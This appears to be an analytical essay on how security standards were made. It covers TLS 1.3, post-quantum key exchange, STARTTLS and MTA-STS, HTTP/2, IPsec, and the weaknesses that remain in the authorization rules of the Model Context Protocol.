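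NIST later took up the companies' problem. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence worked with banks and security vendors to demonstrate several ways of monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic, and described them in a guide, SP 1800-37. In one, servers share a Diffie-Hellman key with the monitoring system, which gives up some forward secrecy, but they replace the key regularly so that a stolen one decrypts only the traffic from a limited period. In another, each server sends the monitoring system the separate keys for every connection. This keeps ephemeral key exchange, but the organisation has to guard the exported keys for as long as it stores them. A third uses a proxy.

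None of these methods required a change to TLS 1.3. The companies had been right that they would need a replacement for static RSA, but wrong that it had to be part of the standard.

### What four years of review bought

The IETF published the first working group draft of TLS 1.3 in April 2014 and the final standard more than four years and 28 drafts later. Researchers tried to prove the drafts secure while the group could still change them. This analysis, rather than the number of drafts, set TLS 1.3 apart from OAuth 2.0, whose core document reached revision 31.

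Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that checks whether a protocol has a stated security property. They included a planned feature that would let a client identify itself with a certificate later in a connection, and found that the combination would let a malicious server impersonate one of its clients to another server. The group changed the design. If the researchers had found the flaw after the standard was published, the fix would have needed a new document and years of updates, as OAuth's repairs did.

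The group also closed the gap that Logjam exploited, which was that the server's signature did not cover the choice of cipher suite. A TLS 1.3 server signs a hash of the whole handshake up to that point, including the options the client offered. If an attacker removes the stronger options, the signature no longer matches what the client sent, and the client ends the connection.

In the final year, the work shifted from cryptography toward compatibility. When browser makers tested the drafts, some firewalls and other network devices dropped connections that advertised an unfamiliar version. Falling back to earlier versions, as browsers had done before, would have brought back the problem that POODLE exploited. The group instead made the handshake look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection, which those devices let through. This delayed the standard but let browsers turn on TLS 1.3 without keeping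 a fallback to weaker versions.

### A round trip saved by weakening replay protection

The same careful process produced 0-RTT, a feature that weakens two protections to save time. A new TLS 1.3 connection needs one round trip before the client can send its request. With 0-RTT, a client that has connected before sends the request in its first message, encrypted with a key from the earlier connection. If a message takes 50 milliseconds each way, this saves 100 milliseconds. Google's experimental protocol QUIC already offered a similar feature.

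In an ordinary handshake, the server contributes a new random value, so it won't accept a replayed recording of an old connection. With 0-RTT, the client sends its request before it has received anything new from the server. An attacker can copy that first message and send it again, even without being able to read it. The server may then carry out the request twice, which is harmless if the request loads a news page but not if it pays an invoice.

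Servers can prevent most replays by keeping a record of the messages they have accepted. This is difficult for a large website, because its servers may be on several continents and would have to share that record almost instantly. RFC 8446 says only that servers SHOULD provide this protection and notes that some will not. Clients can't tell which servers do, so they MUST send only data that they consider safe to replay.

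Early data sent this way also lacks forward secrecy against theft of the leftover key. So TLS 1.3 requires forward secrecy whenever the two sides use public keys to agree on a secret, but not for all the data they send.

Colm MacCárthaigh of Amazon reviewed 0-RTT in 2017 and argued for stronger protection against replay. Later drafts described the available defences in more detail, but the main one remained a recommendation (SHOULD). The group did forbid applications to use 0-RTT until a profile specifies which messages are safe to send that way. The profile for web traffic, RFC 8470, appeared in September 2018 and lets a server tell a client to resend its request after the handshake.

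0-RTT looks like a case of vendor interests rather than haste, since nobody was in a hurry in 2017. Companies with large websites wanted faster connections, and full replay protection would have been expensive for them to build. However, users also gain from faster pages, and a server can decline early data. Unlike the banks' request, 0-RTT had the support of companies that were going to deploy TLS 1.3 on the public web.

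### Post-quantum keys without a classical backup

A large quantum computer could compute *a* from *g*<sup>a</sup>, so ephemeral keys would no longer protect recorded traffic. In August 2024, NIST standardised a replacement for Diffie-Hellman called ML-KEM. The client sends a public key, the server uses it to encrypt a shared secret, and the client decrypts the secret. Cryptographers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can break ML-KEM, but they have studied it less than Diffie-Hellman.

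Most software that supports ML-KEM on the web combines it with elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman. An attacker has to break both parts of this hybrid to read a recorded connection. The IETF-recommended hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, became part of RFC 10024 in August 2026. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies a version without the elliptic-curve part, which the working group has argued over since April 2025.

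| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Call to adopt the draft | 23 in favour, 6 against, 1 ambivalent; adopted |
| November 2025 | First final review in the group | No consensus to publish as written |
| February 2026 | Second final review | More revisions and another review |
| June and July 2026 | Third final review | Chairs declare rough consensus |
| July and August 2026 | Review by the whole IETF | Sent on for publication |
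| October 2026 | RFC Editor's queue | Awaiting publication |

Much of the demand came from organisations that follow government rules. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's rules for systems that hold classified information, prescribes ML-KEM, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a 1 January deadline under those rules. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the standards bodies for Wi-Fi and open mobile networks supported publication, while 3GPP, which standardises mobile telephony, asked for stable documents to refer to. Slides for the IETF's November 2025 meeting gave a simpler reason, "I want to be able to do it".

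A technical argument also came from John Mattsson of Ericsson, who wanted the smallest version of ML-KEM for internal telecoms networks, where old equipment may drop a first message that doesn't fit in one packet. Its public key takes 800 bytes, compared with 1,216 for the recommended hybrid, but a hybrid built on the same small version would take only 832. Mattsson said he would have argued harder for that smaller hybrid if he had seen the need in time. By late 2025 it was too late to add one to the current long-term release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which already included ML-KEM on its own.

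Opponents argued that the backup adds almost no overhead. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, put it at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM, they may be able to read every recorded connection that relied on it alone. The cryptographers Nadim Kobeissi, Tanja Lange and Daniel J. Bernstein all opposed publication. Kaduk, in *Ben Kaduk's review of draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-05*, opposed an early version for a different reason, which was that it described part of the handshake incorrectly.

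Supporters answered that hybrids are more complicated to build and maintain, and that their classical half will be worthless once quantum computers arrive. Dukhovni (2026) defended publication because it would give people who choose ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. The registry of TLS options marks the recommended hybrid "Y" and ML-KEM alone "N", meaning the IETF has made no statement about whether ML-KEM alone is suitable.

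Some participants wanted a "D", for discouraged. The objection in the slides was that this would put ML-KEM in the same group as export ciphers and options that don't encrypt at all. Lange expected readers to treat any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of its status in the registry. Ivezic, a consultant who thinks the group reached a defensible answer, agrees that procurement officers tend to stop reading once they see "RFC".

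The way the chairs judged consensus also caused a dispute. Salowey (2025), one of the chairs, reported in December that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the draft unchanged, but that many others wanted changes and a small, vocal group wanted no publication at all. After the third review, the chairs put support at about seven in ten among established participants and people with proven expertise. When an official at the European Commission asked how they had arrived at that figure, they declined to release any further analysis, so outsiders cannot check their judgment, though it may well have been right.

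Bernstein appealed repeatedly and accused the NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography. The NSA does have influence as a customer, because its purchasing rules created demand for the option. But that influence doesn't show that the NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM, which its own rules require for classified systems.

The working group had less power here than in 2018. ML-KEM on its own already had registry entries and was in widely used software, so a refusal would not have removed it. The danger to users who don't want it is also smaller, because a client that offers only hybrids can't end up with ML-KEM alone, whereas a client can't easily detect a server that reuses its Diffie-Hellman key. Users are most at risk if their software accepts both hybrids and ML-KEM alone without their knowledge.

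New findings complicated the argument in December 2026, when the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The government did not say which algorithms were affected (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum methods and listed algorithms to check. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the algorithms missing from the list.

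If Valsorda is right, the elliptic-curve half of the recommended hybrid protects much less than its supporters expected, and ML-KEM already provides most of the protection. But a method trusted for decades would also have weakened without public warning, which is the risk that hybrids exist to cover. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The NSA, which had previously advised against hybrids, now allows them under RFC 10024. Valsorda thinks the NSA changed its position because the recommended hybrid is the post-quantum option that most software already supports.

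## Optional encryption in email, HTTP/2 and IPsec

The TLS working group decides how TLS works, but the designers of other protocols decide whether to require it. The standard for passing email between servers leaves encryption optional, and so does HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages. Browsers encrypt all their HTTP/2 traffic anyway, but many mail servers still send messages unencrypted if someone interferes with the connection. IPsec, which protects individual Internet packets, offered so many kinds of protection that users could easily choose an insecure one.

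### How STARTTLS upgrades a mail connection

To deliver a message, a mail server looks up the recipient's domain, connects to the server listed there and sends the message over SMTP, a protocol from 1981 that had no encryption. Hoffman (2002), in *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over Transport Layer Security*, specifies STARTTLS, a command that turns the open connection into an encrypted one:

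1. The sending server connects and asks which features the receiving server supports.
2. The receiving server replies with a list. If it can encrypt, the list includes STARTTLS.
3. The sending server gives the STARTTLS command, and the two carry out a TLS handshake.
4. Both forget what they learned from each other before the handshake, because someone could have altered it, and the sending server asks for the list again.
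5. The sending server delivers the message over the encrypted connection.

The first two steps are unencrypted, so an attacker who can change the traffic only has to delete one line from the list in step 2, and the sending server will conclude that encryption isn't available. This is a much easier downgrade than FREAK or POODLE because it involves no cryptography. Hoffman's specification describes the attack and requires mail software to let administrators insist on TLS for selected servers.

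But the specification also says that a server receiving mail from the public MUST NOT require STARTTLS, on the grounds that this would damage the interoperability of Internet mail. The 1999 version, Hoffman's *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over TLS*, contained the same rule and reason. The rule made sense then, because a server that required a brand-new feature would have turned away almost all its mail. However, neither version specifies when the rule should end. Unlike most of the standards in the earlier cases, this one forbids a careful party from being strict.

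Certificates don't help much either. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) explains that a sending server that receives a certificate it doesn't trust can accept it, send the message unencrypted or refuse to send it. Most accept it because the message still arrives and a passive eavesdropper can't read it, but this allows an impostor to read the message.

### What the 2015 measurement found

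*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) combined 16 months of Gmail's connection records with a scan of mail servers across the Internet. Between January 2014 and April 2015, the share of Gmail's messages sent over TLS rose from 52% to 80% for outgoing mail and from 33% to 60% for incoming mail. Much of the growth came in sudden jumps. The outgoing share rose from 47% to 71% in three weeks of May 2014, probably because Yahoo and Outlook turned on TLS.

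To look for interference, the researchers connected to every public mail server they could find and sent the STARTTLS command. When a server doesn't understand a command, its error message often repeats it, which shows what reached the server. Some had received a row of Xs instead. Others sent a feature list in which something had overwritten STARTTLS on its way back. The researchers found signs of such tampering on 41,405 servers.

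During one week in April 2015, a small share of Gmail's incoming mail came from these servers. The share was more than 20% in seven countries, and 96% in Tunisia.

Security products were often responsible. The Xs matched an advertised feature of Cisco firewalls, which removed the command so they could inspect mail for threats. Durumeric and colleagues could not confirm that Cisco devices caused every case. They noted that Cisco's documentation didn't discuss the drawbacks, so administrators may not have known they were exposing users' mail to anyone further along the route.

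Defaults also mattered. Postfix and qmail, which ran on nearly 35% of identifiable mail servers, sent everything unencrypted unless an administrator changed the settings. The five most popular mail programs all sent messages unencrypted if STARTTLS was missing. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that providers could not refuse unencrypted delivery until nearly everyone supported encryption. If Gmail had refused it, it would have lost about 40% of its incoming mail.

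### MTA-STS lets a domain insist on encryption

In 2018 engineers from Google, Microsoft, Comcast and Oath, which then owned Yahoo, published a way around the problem. *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher and colleagues, 2018) lets a domain announce in advance that its mail servers support TLS. The domain adds a short record to the DNS, the Internet's directory of names, and puts a policy file on a web server. Sending servers fetch the file over HTTPS, so an attacker can't alter it on the way.

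The policy lists the domain's mail servers, specifies how long senders should remember it (up to about a year), and sets a mode. In "enforce" mode, a sending server that supports MTA-STS may deliver only to listed servers that offer TLS with a valid certificate. In "testing" mode, it may report a failure but can still deliver the message. MTA-STS doesn't break the 2002 rule, because the receiving server never has to refuse unencrypted mail.

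| What the attacker does | STARTTLS alone | MTA-STS in enforce mode |
|---|---|---|
| Records the traffic without changing it | Can't read the message | Can't read the message |
| Deletes the offer of encryption | Sender usually delivers in the clear | Sender holds the message and tries again later |
| Redirects the connection to an impostor | Sender usually delivers to the impostor | Sender refuses to deliver |
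| Also blocks the policy before the sender has a copy | There is no policy to block | Sender behaves as with STARTTLS alone |

DANE, an older method, closes the gap in the last row by putting information about the server's key in the DNS. It depends on DNSSEC, which signs DNS records. APNIC reports that only around 5% of domains used DNSSEC in 2024 and that Gmail did not support it. Margolis and colleagues accepted a weaker guarantee so that domains without DNSSEC could have one too.

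Few domains have adopted MTA-STS. According to URIports' *MTA-STS adoption*, 0.3% of the million most popular domains had a published policy in January 2024 and 0.7% did in January 2026. URIports sells MTA-STS hosting, so it has no obvious reason to undercount. About 54% of the domains with a policy used enforce mode, or roughly 4,000 of the million.

The main obstacle seems to be the work involved. Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025), in *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, found that 68,030 of about 87 million domains had policies in September 2024, and that 29.6% of those 68,030 had errors. Most of the errors involved the web server that holds the policy, which has no other role in handling mail. Each domain must also publish its own policy, even if a large provider handles its mail, whereas with DANE one provider can protect every domain that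 uses its servers.

The sending server also has to check the recipient domain's MTA-STS policy. Ashiq and colleagues examined test messages from 2,394 domains and found that 19.6% of the domains checked these policies. They include some of the largest senders. Google enforces the policies on outgoing mail, and Microsoft's *Enhancing mail flow with MTA-STS* announces support for both outgoing and incoming mail.

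Those two companies might be able to do more. Berezin finds in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that they received the mail for 38.6% of popular domains with mail service in July 2026. In 2024 Google and Yahoo made bulk senders publish a DMARC record, which tells receivers what to do with forged messages, but did not require the record to ask for any action against them. Many domains complied, but only 46.9% of those that publish a record ask receivers to quarantine or reject all forgeries. Governments can also set requirements, as New Zealand's has done for its agencies in the *Secure Government Email MTA STS Deployment Guide v1.1*.

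### The case for some protection most of the time

Viktor Dukhovni, who also helped write the DANE standard for mail, made the best case for optional encryption in *Opportunistic Security: Some Protection Most of the Time* (RFC 7435, 2014). Designers often treat a connection as either fully protected or unprotected, so when full protection is too difficult, people end up with none. Dukhovni instead takes unencrypted traffic as the starting point. Software should encrypt whenever the other side can, even if it can't verify who the other side is, and should verify identity when it can. It should not tell users that such a connection is secure. If a domain has published a promise of stronger protection, the software should hold the domain to it.

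This argument was especially persuasive after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In May 2014 the IETF published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, which commits it to countering mass surveillance in its protocols where possible. Working groups have to consider such surveillance and be ready to justify their decisions, but the policy doesn't oblige them to require encryption. An agency that records everything passing through a cable relies on being able to read the traffic unnoticed. Unverified encryption forces it to interfere with individual connections instead, which takes more resources and is easier to detect.

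The email figures support Dukhovni's position for this kind of eavesdropper. Encryption spread quickly without being compulsory, and 94.6% of the sending domains that Ashiq and colleagues examined in 2023 and 2024 used TLS. Those domains came from people who had chosen to test their own mail systems, so the share among all domains may be lower. In *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) completed a TLS handshake with the mail servers of 81% of popular domains that list a mail server. The roughly comparable figure from the 2015 data is about 77%. Some of the remaining domains' servers may not have answered.

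The figures don't support the case for optional encryption against an attacker who changes the traffic. Of the sending domains, 93.2% accepted any certificate unless a policy required otherwise. The gains from optional encryption came mostly in the early years, when requiring it would have cut off a large share of mail. Most senders now encrypt, but everyone still bears the risk of a downgrade so that a small minority can keep sending unencrypted mail. Google's guidelines for senders have required TLS since 2024, despite the old rule against requiring it. Refusing unencrypted mail protects against devices that only garble the STARTTLS command, but not against an attacker who impersonates the receiving server and accepts whatever the sender offers.

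Optional encryption can also make stricter settings dangerous. The encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73% to 50% in October 2014, with the low point on the day Google announced POODLE. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators made mistakes while turning off SSL 3.0. Park and colleagues produced a similar effect deliberately by setting up a mail server that accepted only post-quantum key exchange but still allowed unencrypted mail. They sent it messages from eight providers, six of which could not complete the handshake. Of those six, Google and Proton held the message back, while Mailgun, Yahoo, Outlook and Zoho sent it unencrypted. A browser that removes a weak TLS option normally gets a stronger connection or none, but a mail server that does the same may receive mail with no encryption, so it has to start refusing unencrypted mail before it removes the option.

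### Browser makers decide for HTTP/2

HTTP/2 grew out of SPDY, a Google protocol that speeds up websites by sending many requests over one connection at once. Chrome used SPDY only over TLS. The IETF working group that standardized HTTP/2 had to decide whether to require TLS. In November 2013 the group's chair, Mark Nottingham, proposed using HTTP/2 only for https:// addresses on the open Internet. He pointed out that browser makers could do this without any change to the draft.

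Others objected that certificates were a burden for small sites and for devices on home networks, and that encryption would stop shared caches from storing popular pages. Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote a widely used web cache, argued in *HTTP/2.0: The IETF Is Phoning It In* (2015) that many services had no need for encryption and that some could not legally use it. The group did not reach consensus on requiring encryption. Its standard, RFC 7540, appeared in May 2015, a year after RFC 7258, and defines both encrypted and unencrypted forms of HTTP/2.

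The developers of Firefox and Chrome had already said that they would support only the encrypted form of HTTP/2, and the other major browsers did the same. Almost no visitors could have used a public website that offered only the unencrypted form. Browser makers therefore made encryption mandatory in practice, and the makers of a few AI applications may now have similar power over MCP.

Chrome and Firefox were also strict about the quality of encryption. RFC 7540 lists more than 200 older cipher suites that HTTP/2 connections SHOULD NOT use with TLS 1.2, and software MAY reject a connection that uses one. Both browsers rejected such connections, so site owners had to treat the recommendation as a requirement.

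Browser makers' own interests favoured encryption here. Proxies and firewalls that expected the older protocol often broke unfamiliar traffic, and TLS hid the new protocol from them.

The decision also did little harm, because it didn't cut anyone off. If a site had no certificate, the browser loaded it unencrypted over HTTP/1.1, as before. The browser gave up only some speed, whereas a mail server that refuses unencrypted mail may lose messages. The rule gave site owners a reason to get a certificate, and from December 2015 they could get one free from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit. Encryption became much more common on the web over the next few years, but free certificates and browser warnings must have contributed too, and their effects would be hard to separate from that of HTTP/2.

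Mozilla also tried Dukhovni's approach on the web. Firefox 37, released in March 2015, could encrypt connections to http:// addresses without verifying the server. Mozilla turned the feature off within days because a bug in the underlying mechanism let attackers bypass certificate checks on properly secured sites. Mozilla later restored it, but Chrome never adopted it. Critics worried that site owners would settle for the weaker form instead of getting a certificate. One administrator in the survey by Ashiq and colleagues made the same complaint about MTA-STS, saying it discourages people from deploying DANE because "it offers a false alternative".

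### Too many choices in IPsec

IPsec encrypts or authenticates packets as they leave a computer or network, so the applications that send them need no changes. Companies use it mainly to connect offices and remote staff. The IETF published the second version of IPsec in November 1998, after more than five years of work. Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier reviewed that version in *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (1999).

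Ferguson and Schneier's main criticism of IPsec was its complexity. Its AH packet format could only authenticate, while its ESP format could encrypt, authenticate or do both. Each format worked in either transport mode, which protects a packet's contents, or tunnel mode, which wraps the whole packet in a new one. Users could also combine the formats and choose among several algorithms. Ferguson and Schneier thought IPsec had become this complex because its committee added options to satisfy various factions.

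Ferguson and Schneier argued that people can trust a security system only if experts can analyse it, and that each option makes this harder. Ten independent on-off options give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 configurations. They wanted to remove AH and transport mode and make authentication compulsory in ESP. They also proposed replacing committees with a competition, like the one NIST was then running to choose a new encryption standard. Even so, they considered IPsec better than any existing alternative.

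Later attacks supported the case for compulsory authentication. If ESP encrypts a packet without authenticating it, an attacker can change the encrypted data and learn about the contents from how the receiving system reacts. Steven Bellovin had warned of this in 1996. Kenneth Paterson and Arnold Yau showed in 2006 that they could recover data from Linux's implementation of encryption-only ESP, and a year later Jean Paul Degabriele and Paterson described attacks that worked on any implementation that followed the standards. The standards advised against using encryption alone, but the 1998 version still required products to support it.

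The IETF's December 2005 revision addressed some of the criticism. Its main document, by Stephen Kent and Karen Seo, made AH optional because experience had shown that ESP could do nearly everything AH was needed for. The revision still allowed encryption without authentication but no longer required products to support it. It also replaced eight ways of starting a key exchange with one. It kept transport mode because some users wanted to protect traffic between two computers without the extra data a tunnel adds to each packet.

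A stronger reply is that some choice is necessary. IPsec's original mandatory cipher, DES, had a 56-bit key that became easy to break, and the IETF could replace it without redesigning the protocol. WireGuard, a newer system for the same purpose, allows only one set of algorithms. This makes it much easier to analyse, but if one of those algorithms fails, everyone will have to upgrade to a new version. The reply answers only part of the criticism, though, because being able to replace an algorithm doesn't require several packet formats or an option to leave out authentication.

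In 2013 John Gilmore, who had led an early project to bring IPsec to Linux, suggested that the NSA had encouraged IPsec's complexity through people who took part in the working group. He offered this as speculation, and ordinary compromise explains the complexity well enough. The group had worked for too long for haste to be the explanation.

Requiring IPsec as a whole didn't achieve much either. For years, the standards for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system, made IPsec support a MUST for every device. Like the IETF's general policy, this required the software to be present but didn't require anyone to turn it on. Two computers that had never communicated before still had no simple way to agree on keys and verify each other, and most applications used TLS instead. In 2011 the IETF reduced the requirement to a SHOULD.

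## The Model Context Protocol adds authorization after launch

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched without authorization rules and added them four months later. Email, by comparison, went about 18 years without standard encryption between servers. MCP's maintainers have tightened the authorization rules in three later versions, but following them is still optional, and many deployed servers have no authentication.

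### From local programs to remote services

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application, for example to search a folder or create a calendar event. The application contains an MCP client, which requests the server's list of tools and calls the ones the model selects. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented the protocol as a replacement for the custom connection developers had to build for each new data source.

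The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP, says the protocol was originally designed for a single application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, and a server on the same computer. The application starts the server and exchanges messages with it through a direct channel called stdio. Strangers can't reach such a server over the Internet, which may be why authorization seemed less urgent. The launch specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core and let clients and servers negotiate their own methods.

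But the launch version also let clients reach servers over the web, where anyone who knows a server's address can send it requests. The first common authorization rules came in March 2025, when the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) listed a new framework based on OAuth 2.1.

| Version | Became MUST | Became SHOULD | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Any method the two sides agree on |
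| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE, for those who implement the scheme | Following the scheme over the web; open client registration; limited token lifetimes | Authorization as a whole |
| June 2025 | Servers publish the name of their authorization server; clients name the server a token is for; servers reject tokens meant for others | No major change | Authorization as a whole |
| November 2025 | Clients refuse authorization servers that don't advertise PKCE | Client ID Metadata Documents; naming the scopes a request needs | Authorization as a whole; open registration (was SHOULD); the header that can name scopes (was MUST) |
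| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer if the response includes it, and keep credentials separate for each authorization server | Authorization servers include the issuer | Authorization as a whole; open registration, now deprecated |

The MUSTs from March 2025 onwards apply only to developers who choose both to support authorization, which is OPTIONAL, and to follow the MCP scheme for it, which is a SHOULD for web connections. The general rules in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also let clients and servers negotiate their own methods. A server that accepts a permanent key instead of an OAuth token therefore breaks no absolute requirement.

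### Connecting to a server under the July 2026 rules

Suppose an agent wants to use a remote calendar server for the first time. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the connection works like this:

1. The agent's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with a "401" reply, the web's standard code for missing authorization.
2. The client fetches a file from the server that names its authorization server.
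3. The client fetches the authorization server's description of itself and records its issuer, the web address that identifies it.
4. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with the client's identifier, a PKCE challenge, the scopes it wants and the address of the calendar server.
5. The user agrees, and the browser brings back a one-time code. The response should also contain the issuer.
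6. The client compares that issuer with the one it recorded, then exchanges the code and the PKCE verifier for an access token.
7. The client sends the token with every request, and the calendar server checks that the token is meant for it.

Several of these steps repair weaknesses in the scheme of March 2025.

### Moving logins out of the MCP server

In the March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the client used the MCP server's address to find the login service. It looked for a description of the service at the root of the server's domain and, if it found none, tried fixed paths such as "/authorize" and "/token". In the main example, the MCP server logged the user in and issued tokens itself. The specification allowed a separate authorization server, but a developer who copied the example would have had to run a login service even to offer a search tool.

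The June 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), made the MCP server a resource server and left an authorization server to issue tokens, though the two could still be part of the same system. The MCP server must publish the file in step 2. A company can use that file to point to its existing login system, where its staff already manage consent and revocation.

This didn't stop MCP servers from holding tokens for other services. A server that works with someone's code repository, for instance, needs its own permission to access the service that hosts the repository. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth, 81 connected to another service with this kind of delegated permission. Someone who broke into one of them might be able to steal tokens for many people's accounts at once, as the attackers did at Drift.

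### Tokens for one server

An agent may connect to many servers, including some whose operators the user has little reason to trust. Suppose a calendar server and a weather server use the same authorization server. The agent sends a bearer token to the weather server, whose operator then tries it on the calendar server. The March 2025 version did not explicitly require the calendar server to refuse it.

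Since June 2025, the client has had to name the intended server when it requests permission and when it requests the token. The authorization server records that name in the token as its audience. The calendar server must reject a token whose audience is the weather server. An MCP server also must not pass a client's token to another service, and must obtain a separate one instead.

The protection works only if the authorization server supports it, and an older server may ignore the name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges this and requires clients to send the name anyway. If the token comes back without an audience, the MCP server must reject it or verify in another way that the token is meant for that server. An MCP server that rejects such tokens may therefore not work with some existing login systems.

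Binding a token to one server limits what a thief can do with it, but someone who steals the calendar token can still use it on the calendar.

### Replacing open client registration

A developer using OAuth normally registers an application with each authorization server in advance and receives an identifier for it. This doesn't suit MCP, because a client may connect to servers its developer has never heard of. IETF slides describe the same problem for applications that connect to self-hosted WordPress or Mastodon sites.

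The March 2025 version recommended Dynamic Client Registration, an existing OAuth standard. The client sends its name and return address to the authorization server and receives an identifier immediately. Unless the server adds restrictions, anyone can register any name and return address. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of their 119 servers accepted whatever return address an anonymous registrant supplied. An attacker could register the address of a website they control and have a victim's one-time code sent there. PKCE doesn't prevent this because, as in one of the attacks on FAPI, the attacker already knows the verifier.

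In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol began to recommend Client ID Metadata Documents instead:

1. The client's developer publishes a small file at a secure web address. It contains the client's name and its permitted return addresses.
2. The client uses the address of that file as its identifier.
3. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the address, and refuses any return address that isn't on the list.
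4. The consent page shows the client's name and the host name of the return address.

An attacker can publish such a file too, but only on a domain they control. The Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change describes trust as coming from the client's domain, and lets cautious server operators accept only domains they know.

The method works less well for applications on a user's own computer. Their return address is usually "localhost", which means "this computer", and any program running there can use such an address. A malicious program can therefore present the identifier of a well-known client and receive the code. The July 2026 security rules state that metadata documents can't prevent this on their own. They require the consent page to show the host name and recommend an extra warning for clients that use only localhost. Showing "localhost" doesn't help users much, since honest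 and dishonest programs look the same. The sample file in the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes this kind of client, with localhost return addresses and no way to prove its identity.

Clients can still fall back on open registration. A client that supports every method should try an identifier it already has for that authorization server, then a metadata document, then open registration, and ask the user for an identifier only if those fail. So an authorization server that nobody updates can keep accepting anonymous registrations.

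### Checking who issued the code

An MCP client may use many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, a malicious server tricks the client into sending it a one-time code that came from an honest server. According to the release-candidate announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), this is more of a problem for MCP because a single client typically connects to many servers.

The July 2026 version addresses it by having the authorization server add its issuer to the response that carries the code. If that issuer differs from the one the client recorded, the client must stop before it sends the code anywhere. But including the issuer is a SHOULD for authorization servers, not a MUST. If the issuer is missing, the client must reject the response only if the server whose issuer it recorded has advertised that it always includes one. A malicious server can choose not to advertise this, so the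 client is protected only if the honest server includes its issuer.

The maintainers expect to change this SHOULD to a MUST in a future version but have given no date. They are asking authorization servers to start including the issuer in responses now, so that clients can later reject responses without one. This staged approach is better than the 1999 STARTTLS rule, which had no plan to ever require encryption, but it will work only if the later version appears and clients enforce the requirement.

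### What the July 2026 text still leaves open

The specification lets servers omit authorization, which is reasonable for a server that offers public weather forecasts. It doesn't need to know who is asking, and a login would only get in the way. But the exemption isn't limited to public information, so a server that can delete a customer database may also omit authorization and still comply with the specification.

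Under the specification, local servers that use stdio should not follow the OAuth scheme and should take credentials from their environment instead. The user or an administrator usually puts a key in a settings file or a variable that the server reads when it starts. OAuth between two programs on the same computer would add little. But the local server often uses its key to reach a remote service, and the MCP rules don't require that key to expire, to have a narrow scope or to come from a consent page. The protection therefore depends on what restrictions, if any, the remote service imposes.

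For remote servers, the core flow uses bearer tokens, and the July 2026 version builds on Jones and Hardt's 2012 standard for them, among other documents. It requires clients and servers to store tokens securely but only recommends that authorization servers make them short-lived. Neither MCP nor the OAuth 2.1 security advice that implementers must follow requires sender-constrained tokens, so even a fully compliant MCP server may accept stolen tokens.

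### One scope or six

Under the July 2026 version, clients should request only the access they need. A client often can't tell which scopes it needs, so it should request the ones listed in the server's 401 reply. If the reply lists none, the client should request every scope in the server's published list.

Suppose the calendar server lists six scopes: reading events, creating events, deleting events, sharing calendars, reading contacts and changing settings. The agent only has to read today's appointments.

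| What the server provides | What the client requests | Scopes the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| A 401 reply naming "read events" | 1 scope | 0 |
| A 401 reply naming no scopes | All 6 scopes | 5 |
| No scopes in the reply and no published list | No particular scope, which leaves the choice to the authorization server | Depends on that server |

The server SHOULD name the scope, but it isn't required to. If its developer skips this step, the agent requests every scope on the server's published list, so here it asks for permission to delete events in order to read them. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, which would be "read events" alone and would make the fallback harmless. But the list is called "scopes_supported", and a developer could easily take that to mean every scope the server supports.

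The November 2025 version justified the fallback on the grounds that MCP clients are general-purpose and have little information about any particular service, so requesting everything lets the authorization server and the user decide what to allow. It also described this approach as minimising friction. The July 2026 version kept the rule but dropped the explanation. The reasoning holds if the consent page lets people refuse individual scopes and they do so. If the page offers only "allow" and "cancel", a user who wants to see today's appointments has to grant all six scopes.

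A change in November 2025 made the fallback more likely. The header that can name scopes also tells clients where to find the file in step 2. The June 2025 version required servers to send this header with a 401 reply. The November version let them put the file at a standard address instead. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, this was done to bring MCP into line with the relevant IETF standard. But a server that does this and leaves out the header can't name any scopes in its reply, which weakens a protection that the November version had itself introduced.

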